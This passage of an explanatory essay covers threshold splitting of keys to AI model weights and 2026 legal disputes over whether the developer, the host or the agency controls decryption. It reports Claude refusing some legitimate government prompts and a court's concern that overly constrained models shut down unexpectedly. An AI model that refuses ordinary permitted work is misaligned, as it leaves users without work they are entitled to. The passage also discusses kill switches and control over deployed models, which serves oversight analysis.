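The threshold also determines who can block decryption. Once n − k + 1 holders refuse, only k − 1 are left, which is one too few. The group can lose n − k shares and still decrypt. Adding the number of holders needed to decrypt to the number needed to block gives the same total whatever the threshold:

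k + (n − k + 1) = n + 1

When three parties hold shares of a key and any k of them can decrypt, an attacker must coerce k holders to force decryption, or 4 − k holders to force a refusal. Raising k by one means the attacker must coerce one more holder to force decryption but one fewer to force a refusal, so no choice of k improves protection against both.

In 1979, Adi Shamir published the best-known method of splitting a key. For a 2-of-3 split, software draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value, then gives each holder a different point elsewhere on the line. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can reconstruct it and recover the key. One point alone is useless, because a line can be drawn to it from any possible key value on the axis.

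A tiny example uses arithmetic that wraps around at 11, much as a clock wraps around at 12. If the secret is 7 and the randomly chosen slope is 5, the line is:

f(x) = 7 + 5x (mod 11)

The developer gets f(1) = 1, the host gets f(2) = 6, and the agency gets f(3) = 0. If the developer and host combine their shares, they see that the line rises by 5 from one point to the next. Going back one step from the developer's point gives 1 − 5 = −4, which wraps around to 7, the secret. The developer alone can't rule out any of the 11 possible secrets, since for each one there is a slope that gives f(1) = 1. A real system uses a very large prime number instead of 11 and, for a threshold k above two, a curve that takes k points to determine instead of a line.

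This method exposes the whole key to two machines, the one that creates the shares and the one that combines them. Threshold decryption avoids the second exposure. Each holder uses its own share to do part of the decryption, and software combines the partial results without assembling the key.

The parties can also get k-of-n control over a data key d with ordinary encryption. For 3-of-3, the developer, host and agency each have a wrapping key (kD, kH and kA), and each adds a layer:

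E = Encrypt(kD, Encrypt(kA, Encrypt(kH, d)))

A 1-of-3 scheme stores three copies of the data key, each wrapped with a different party's key. A 2-of-3 scheme stores one copy for each pair of parties, wrapped with both of their keys. A model with 256 data keys then needs 768 wrapped copies, which take up only a few dozen kilobytes. The order of the layers matters because whoever removes the last one sees the plaintext data key. An external key store on AWS is already a 2-of-2 scheme of this kind, and AWS removes the last layer.

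### Three thresholds for three parties

| | 1-of-3 | 2-of-3 | 3-of-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders needed to decrypt | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Holders needed to block | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Shares the group can lose | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of losing the key, if each share has a 1% chance of loss | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 3% |
| Chance of a thief obtaining the key, if each share has a 1% chance of theft | 3% | 0.03% | 0.0001% |

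The figures for loss come from counting the ways to lose too many shares. A 3-of-3 key fails unless all three shares survive, while a 2-of-3 key fails only if at least two are lost:

3-of-3: 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.0297, or about 3%

2-of-3: (3 × 0.01² × 0.99) + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or about 0.03%

Tolerating the loss of one share makes the key about 100 times less likely to fail. The theft figures are the same numbers in reverse order, because a thief needs k shares and the holders lose the key once n − k + 1 shares are missing.

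Under 1-of-3, any party can load the model alone. This suits an agency that worries mainly about outages, but the weights are only as safe as the holder who is most careless or easiest to coerce. The developer also can't revoke access unless both the host and the agency agree to stop decrypting the weights.

Under 3-of-3, each party has a veto. A government must get all three to cooperate to copy the weights by this route, but needs only one to shut the model down. An order to the developer alone, like the June directive, would be enough for a shutdown.

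With a 2-of-3 key, no single party has a veto. If the developer and the agency disagree, the host decides. It can side with the agency and keep the model loading against the developer's wishes, or side with the developer and stop it. Cloud companies may not want that role, and the developer and agency would be wise to specify in the contract when the host must side with each of them.

The threshold also affects everyday reliability if the holders have to approve each load as it happens. Suppose each party's key system is available 99.9 percent of the time and the systems fail independently. A 3-of-3 scheme would then be unavailable for about 26 hours a year, compared with about a minute and a half for a 2-of-3 scheme. An agency that accepted 3-of-3 for security would probably notice the difference during its first large restart.

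All these figures assume that the shares fail independently. If there were also a 0.5 percent chance that a single event would destroy two shares, such as a fire in a building where two parties keep their only backups, a 2-of-3 key would fail about 0.53 percent of the time, roughly 18 times the figure in the table.

### A lost share in the cryptologists' election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic society for cryptographers, learned in 2025 how fragile a split key can be when every holder is needed to use it. The IACR has elected board members every year since 2010 with an online voting system called Helios, according to *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), a scholarly introduction to electronic voting. In the 2025 election, three members of the election committee acted as trustees, and Helios could decrypt the result only if all three contributed.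 The association chose this 3-of-3 key so that two trustees couldn't conspire to read individual votes or fix the outcome.

One trustee, Moti Yung, lost a private key, so nobody could decrypt the election result. The association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in an announcement that Gutmann (2025) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list in *When your security is too secure*. It threw out a month of voting for seven positions (Heise, *WTF*) and reran the election. It also adopted a written procedure for handling the keys and changed the threshold so that two of the three trustees could decrypt the result.

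In a comment on *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025), Gary Sturgess correctly objected that if the IACR had required three trustees to prevent two from colluding, a threshold of two would allow that collusion. Another reader, Clive Robinson, proposed five trustees and a threshold of three. With a 1 percent chance of losing each share, a 3-of-5 key would fail only about 0.001 percent of the time, and two dishonest trustees still couldn't decrypt anything. The IACR would have to find two more people it trusts and get at least three of the five to take part.

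The case also gives a rough check on the 1 percent assumption. If all 16 annual elections from 2010 to 2025 had three trustees, there were 48 shares and one publicly known loss, or about 2 percent per share. One event is weak evidence, and these holders were professional cryptographers, but 1 percent doesn't look pessimistic.

Losing a share of a model's key would do that much harm only if nobody could supply a fresh copy of the weights. But in a dispute, the other parties can't easily tell a lost share from a refusal to use it. A developer that wanted to withdraw its model under a 3-of-3 key could claim to have lost its share, and so could an employee acting under a threat. A contract could require each holder to prove every month that its share still works, which would at least make a sudden loss look suspicious.

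### When one government can command two holders

In a US government cloud, one government has power over the developer, the host and the agency, even though the arithmetic of key splitting counts them as separate parties. The agency is part of that government, and the host is usually an American company that sells heavily to it and must obey its courts and export rules. With a 2-of-3 key, the government may already have one share through the agency and could get the second by pressuring the host. It could then load the model over the developer's objection, without needing the developer's share.

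An unequal split of key shares can prevent the host and agency from decrypting the weights without the developer. Suppose decryption requires three of four shares, and the developer holds two while the host and agency hold one each. The host and agency have only two shares between them, while the developer needs just one of them to decrypt. The system therefore still works if either the host or the agency loses its share. But the developer can now block decryption alone, so a government that wants the model shut down needs to pressure only the developer. If the agency held the extra share instead, it could block decryption alone, and it could decrypt with the host without the developer.

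The parties could also add an independent custodian that is harder for the same government to command. Any American custodian is subject to American courts, and a foreign one is unlikely to get approval to hold a key to classified systems. But an independent custodian may still delay decryption by insisting on a written order, challenging it in court, and telling the developer unless the law forbids it. A week's delay might give the developer time to get a court ruling before anyone decrypts the files.

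Without protected memory on the servers, splitting the key doesn't stop the host from reading the weights once the model loads. A government could then get around a 3-of-3 arrangement by waiting for a routine restart that all three parties had approved and ordering the host to copy the weights from memory.

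## Whether the developer, the host or the agency should control decryption

A key policy determines which party can stop a model from loading, but not which party should be able to. Anthropic and the US Department of War disputed a closely related question in 2026. Their court cases are the best public evidence of how much control a developer keeps over a model after a government has it.

### The quarrel over two forbidden uses

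US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Department had dedicated versions called Claude Gov. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the two cases, set out this history in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

Anthropic limits its commercial models through training, through software that monitors for harmful activity and can intervene, and through a usage policy that customers must accept. Claude Gov's weaker monitoring software recorded risk scores for prompts but couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The usage policy for the Department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two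 contractual limits and couldn't directly see how the Department used the model.

In fall 2025 the Department told Anthropic to accept a new term allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible.

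Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. Hegseth said the Department had other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He said that if Anthropic didn't accept the term by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger and the other as indispensable.

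Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. He signed the formal designation on March 3.

### What Anthropic could do to a delivered model

The Department's written justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during military operations. He also wrote that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits.

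Michael's third complaint was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. The operation was apparently the January raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, according to media reports cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on an AI news site. Before the designation, Amodei told the Department that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael didn't identify anything the company had done to stop it.

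Anthropic answered with a declaration from its head of public sector work, Thiyagu Ramasamy, which made four main points:

- Anthropic only hands the model over, either to the Department or to one of its main contractors.
- A delivered model doesn't change. Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or read the Department's prompts.
- Anthropic can't patch a model as it would ordinary software. It has to train a new one, which replaces the old one completely.
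- The cloud companies and the Department test each new model before the Department approves it, and Anthropic doesn't supervise the tests.

Ramasamy works for Anthropic, but the Department offered no evidence against his account and relied on his description of the testing in its own argument. The Department's position also changed. On March 17, Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk in new versions, and the Department's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not its "true concern." Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic has no access to a deployed model.

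The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In an April 8 order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the judges told both sides to explain whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. Anthropic replied that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, the company has no visibility into it, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch," according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

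This evidence concerns access to the model and doesn't identify who holds the encryption keys. Withdrawing a key mainly stops future loads, so a developer that can't shut down a running model might still be able to block the next load by refusing to unwrap the key. Anthropic's denial would be misleading if the company could do this, so the denial makes it less likely that Anthropic controls a key that Claude Gov depends on. The denial doesn't show whether the host, the contractor or the Department controls that key instead.

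### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Judge Lin, in a federal district court | Three judges of the D.C. Circuit |
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
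| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Date of ruling | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Free-speech claim | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |

Judge Lin held that the law in her case covers covert acts such as sabotage or a hidden flaw, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The Department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, meaning one whose inner workings people can't readily inspect, and the judge noted that many defense technology suppliers could hide something harmful in an update. She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public and had not given the company a hearing first. The judge ruled for the government on the claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and on claims against agencies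 that had taken no action or only interim steps. She also stressed that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit held on September 25 that a supply chain risk under the 2018 law includes the risk that somebody will manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the person's motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny quotes their view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

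Katsas and Rao reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Department can't keep using AI "trapped in amber." They also relied on the limits built into the model, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), but did not find that Anthropic had a kill switch.

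The majority also rejected Anthropic's other arguments. It held that Hegseth could make a clean break instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude, and that any failure to give early notice was harmless because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and Hegseth turned the company down. It also found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it favored AI regulation.

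Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists manipulation alongside words such as "sabotage," and she read manipulation as covering only deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law, and neither court found that Anthropic could reach into a running model. Claude remains excluded from the Department's systems and from contractors' work for the Department. Judge Lin's ruling blocks both the ban across the rest of the government and the order that military contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic.

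The D.C. Circuit's decision may not be final. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

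If the majority's reading stands, holding a key could itself count against a supplier. A party that can refuse to unwrap a data key can deny a model's function, and the majority's definition doesn't depend on whether the party has a good reason to refuse. Anthropic lost even though the court didn't find that it had any such power over a deployed copy. The Department would have a simpler case against a developer that insisted on approving every load of its model.

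### What a developer decides before delivery

A developer with no power over a deployed copy still has two powers that encryption doesn't affect. It decides how to train the model to behave and whether to supply the next version.

A model can refuse a user's requests because of its training, without anybody interfering. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Judge Lin saw no evidence that the agency thought the limits were malicious. A refusal can look much like a shutdown to someone whose work has stopped, but holding every key to the model would not have prevented these refusals, because the agency would still have been running the same model.

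Testing gives an agency some protection. The Department can try each version on realistic tasks, compare the results with human answers, and reject the version or keep the old one. Judge Lin noted that the Department's records contain no explanation of why such testing would be inadequate. The best argument for the Department came from the judges at the May hearing. Katsas said the model might still be unpredictable, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Tests cover only the situations that testers think to try. But that is a reason for caution about every frontier model, and the Department still buys them.

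The second power, over supply, matters more as a model ages. An agency with the weights and the keys could keep running an old version for years after a dispute with the developer, but it wouldn't get the improvements that other customers get. The D.C. Circuit observed in April that the Department relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude. Controlling decryption protects an agency from suddenly losing its current model, but the agency would still need a second supplier to get newer models if the developer stopped providing them.

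OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department as Anthropic's relationship with it was collapsing. Judge Lin's order describes OpenAI's agreement through a memorandum that Amodei sent his staff on February 27 and a news site later published. Amodei wrote that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the Department had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater." He was writing about a rival on the day the government cut off his company, so his opinion is weak evidence about how well the layer works.

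How much control OpenAI keeps would depend on who operates that layer. If it is software that screens requests, and OpenAI runs and updates it, OpenAI could block one type of use within hours without affecting the rest of the service. Anthropic had no such power over Claude Gov. If the Department runs a fixed copy of the software, OpenAI's position after delivery would be close to Anthropic's. An agency that wants to avoid a supplier's veto therefore needs to ask who can change the screening software as well as who can change the key policy.

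### The case for the developer

The argument for giving the developer control starts from its responsibility for the weights:

1. A stolen or badly misused model can harm people far outside the deployment it came from.
2. The developer has a duty to prevent that.
3. A developer sometimes learns after delivery that a version is unsafe and needs to withdraw it.
4. It can't reliably do these things unless it controls decryption.

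The first premise is hard to dispute, because nobody can recall a stolen copy and a thief can strip out its safeguards.

The developer has a good claim to decide which machines may load the weights, because a theft from one agency's deployment could damage the developer's business everywhere and put a dangerous model in hostile hands. The agency is protecting only that deployment. It might reply that it still does more than the developer to prevent theft, since it guards the building, vets the staff and watches the network. Anthropic, for example, couldn't see the prompts sent to Claude Gov, so it was badly placed to notice a thief. The developer's claim doesn't rule out giving the agency a say too.

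The duty to prevent misuse is more contentious because the agency itself may be the suspected misuser. The Department held that the law sets the limits on what it may do and that a supplier should not add more. Amodei replied that Anthropic's limits came from its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, not from second-guessing the military's expertise. His argument is persuasive for autonomous weapons, where reliability is a technical matter that the developer understands well, but less so for surveillance, where Anthropic was partly concerned that the law was out of date.

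Even if Anthropic was right about both uses, controlling the key would be a poor way to enforce its limits. A KMS receives requests to unwrap data keys but does not receive prompts, so a developer that withdrew the key to stop surveillance would also stop translation, maintenance planning and everything else the agency did with the model. The developer would also have to find out about the surveillance first, which Anthropic had no direct means of doing.

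A stronger reason for developer control is that the developer could withdraw an unsafe model. An agency could object that a developer might call a model unsafe as a pretext during a dispute, or might correctly identify a flaw but misjudge the harm of losing the model without warning. The developer can reply that it sees failures across many customers, so it may know about a serious flaw before any one agency does. It can also offer to show its evidence and give notice before withdrawing the model.

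Governments sometimes want developers to be able to cut off access to their models. In March, the administration objected to Anthropic's supposed ability to switch off Claude, but in June it ordered the company to suspend foreigners' access to two models. Anthropic could comply because it or its cloud partners ran the service. On an isolated government network, officials would have needed help from the agency or the host.

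However, an agency that accepts the warning can withdraw the model by shutting down its servers. The developer needs control of decryption only when the agency refuses. The fourth premise therefore depends on how often a developer will be right about a grave danger while the agency insists on keeping the model. Such cases may be rare, but even one could cause very great harm.

### The case for the agency

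The argument for the agency is about who may decide what a government does:

1. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military operates.
2. Anyone who can stop a model during an operation has a share in that decision.
3. An outside party that controls decryption can stop the model.
4. An emergency leaves no time to negotiate with that party or take it to court.

Both sides in the litigation accept the first premise. Amodei said publicly that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) agrees that the Department may choose its contractors and negotiate their terms. Katsas wrote that balancing the risks is a job for the President and the Secretary of War.

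The parties disagreed about what counts as a veto. A supplier that states its limits before signing a contract doesn't stop any operation, because the customer can buy from somebody else. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, disagrees. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of AI that the military depends on.

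The time the Department needed to stop using Anthropic's products supports Thayer, because a customer that takes this long to change suppliers can't treat a refusal as an ordinary commercial inconvenience. In early March, the Department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove the products. In September, the Department was still aiming to finish moving its classified work by October, about seven months after the order.

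But Hegseth's word "veto" overstated what Anthropic had. The company couldn't see or block a forbidden use, so it could only complain, sue or stop supplying new versions. Control over decryption would be much closer to a real veto, so the Department's argument applies better to developer-held keys than it did to Anthropic's contract.

A loaded model keeps running after someone withdraws its key, which weakens the third premise but does not refute it. An agency could gain some time in a crisis by leaving its servers on, but the outside party would still have power over it, because a crisis is also when the agency is most likely to need restarts or extra servers. An agency worried about a hostile key holder might also put off security updates to avoid restarting.

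An opponent of agency control might argue that in an emergency the government can legally compel a supplier to act. Legal compulsion also leaves a record that a court can examine. The threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that officials thought they had this option, but Hegseth chose the designation instead, so the threat was never tested. The agency could reply that even a successful order takes time and needs the developer's staff to carry it out, perhaps at night during an attack. An emergency key that the agency could use only under agreed conditions would solve most of that problem, but once the agency had used it, the developer could no longer be sure that nobody had copied the weights.

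A deeper objection is that an agency's control is not the same as public control. Congress and the courts are public authorities too, and an agency that can run a powerful model without anyone else's help faces one less practical obstacle to using it unlawfully. The usual answer is that a private company is a poor substitute for legal oversight, because voters can't remove its executives and its owners could change its principles. That answer is convincing about who should make the rules, but it is less reassuring when the rules don't exist yet, which is roughly how Anthropic saw surveillance law.

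The agency needs assurance that the model will load when officials want it, but its argument doesn't require the ability to copy the weights. An enclave that runs only approved software could provide that assurance while keeping the weights unreadable to agency staff.

### The case for the host

The host played a small part in the litigation, but it has a practical argument of its own:

1. A service that may fail at any hour needs someone who can restore decryption at any hour.
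2. The host runs the machines, so it usually notices a failure or an intruder first and can respond fastest.
3. On ordinary servers the host can already read the weights in memory, so giving it the key adds little risk.
4. The host has less of a stake than the other two in how the agency uses the model.

The first two premises are largely true, but it doesn't follow that the host should write the rules. The host needs permission to use the key when it restarts a server, but the developer or the agency can grant that in advance and still control the policy. The host can respond to an intruder by isolating the affected machine or by no longer accepting requests, neither of which involves the key.

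A host could fairly reply that it sometimes needs more than permission to use the key. If an intruder has taken over the login that unwraps data keys, somebody has to revoke that login's permission within minutes, and the developer's duty officer may not respond in time. This is a good reason to let the host suspend access briefly, but a much weaker reason to let it grant access to new machines or destroy the key.

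The third premise holds for many current deployments as far as theft is concerned. But control of the policy would also let the host openly load the model on as many machines as it liked after the developer had withdrawn it. The premise fails where confidential computing works as intended, and giving the host the key would undo much of that protection.

The claim that the host is neutral is the weakest of the four. Anthropic's disclosure to the D.C. Circuit lists Google and Amazon Web Services as each owning at least 10 percent of its stock. Both companies host Claude and sell cloud services to the US government. Google also competes with Anthropic through Gemini. In a dispute over whether Claude should keep running, either company would have money at stake on both sides.

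Defenders of host control could say that these opposing interests make the host cautious, since it would lose by offending either customer. But the host might also be reluctant to act at all, or might side with whichever customer could hurt it more. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law, that could well be the government. If "any person" can be a supply chain risk by denying a product's function, a host that stopped serving a model at the developer's request might risk the same designation as Anthropic.
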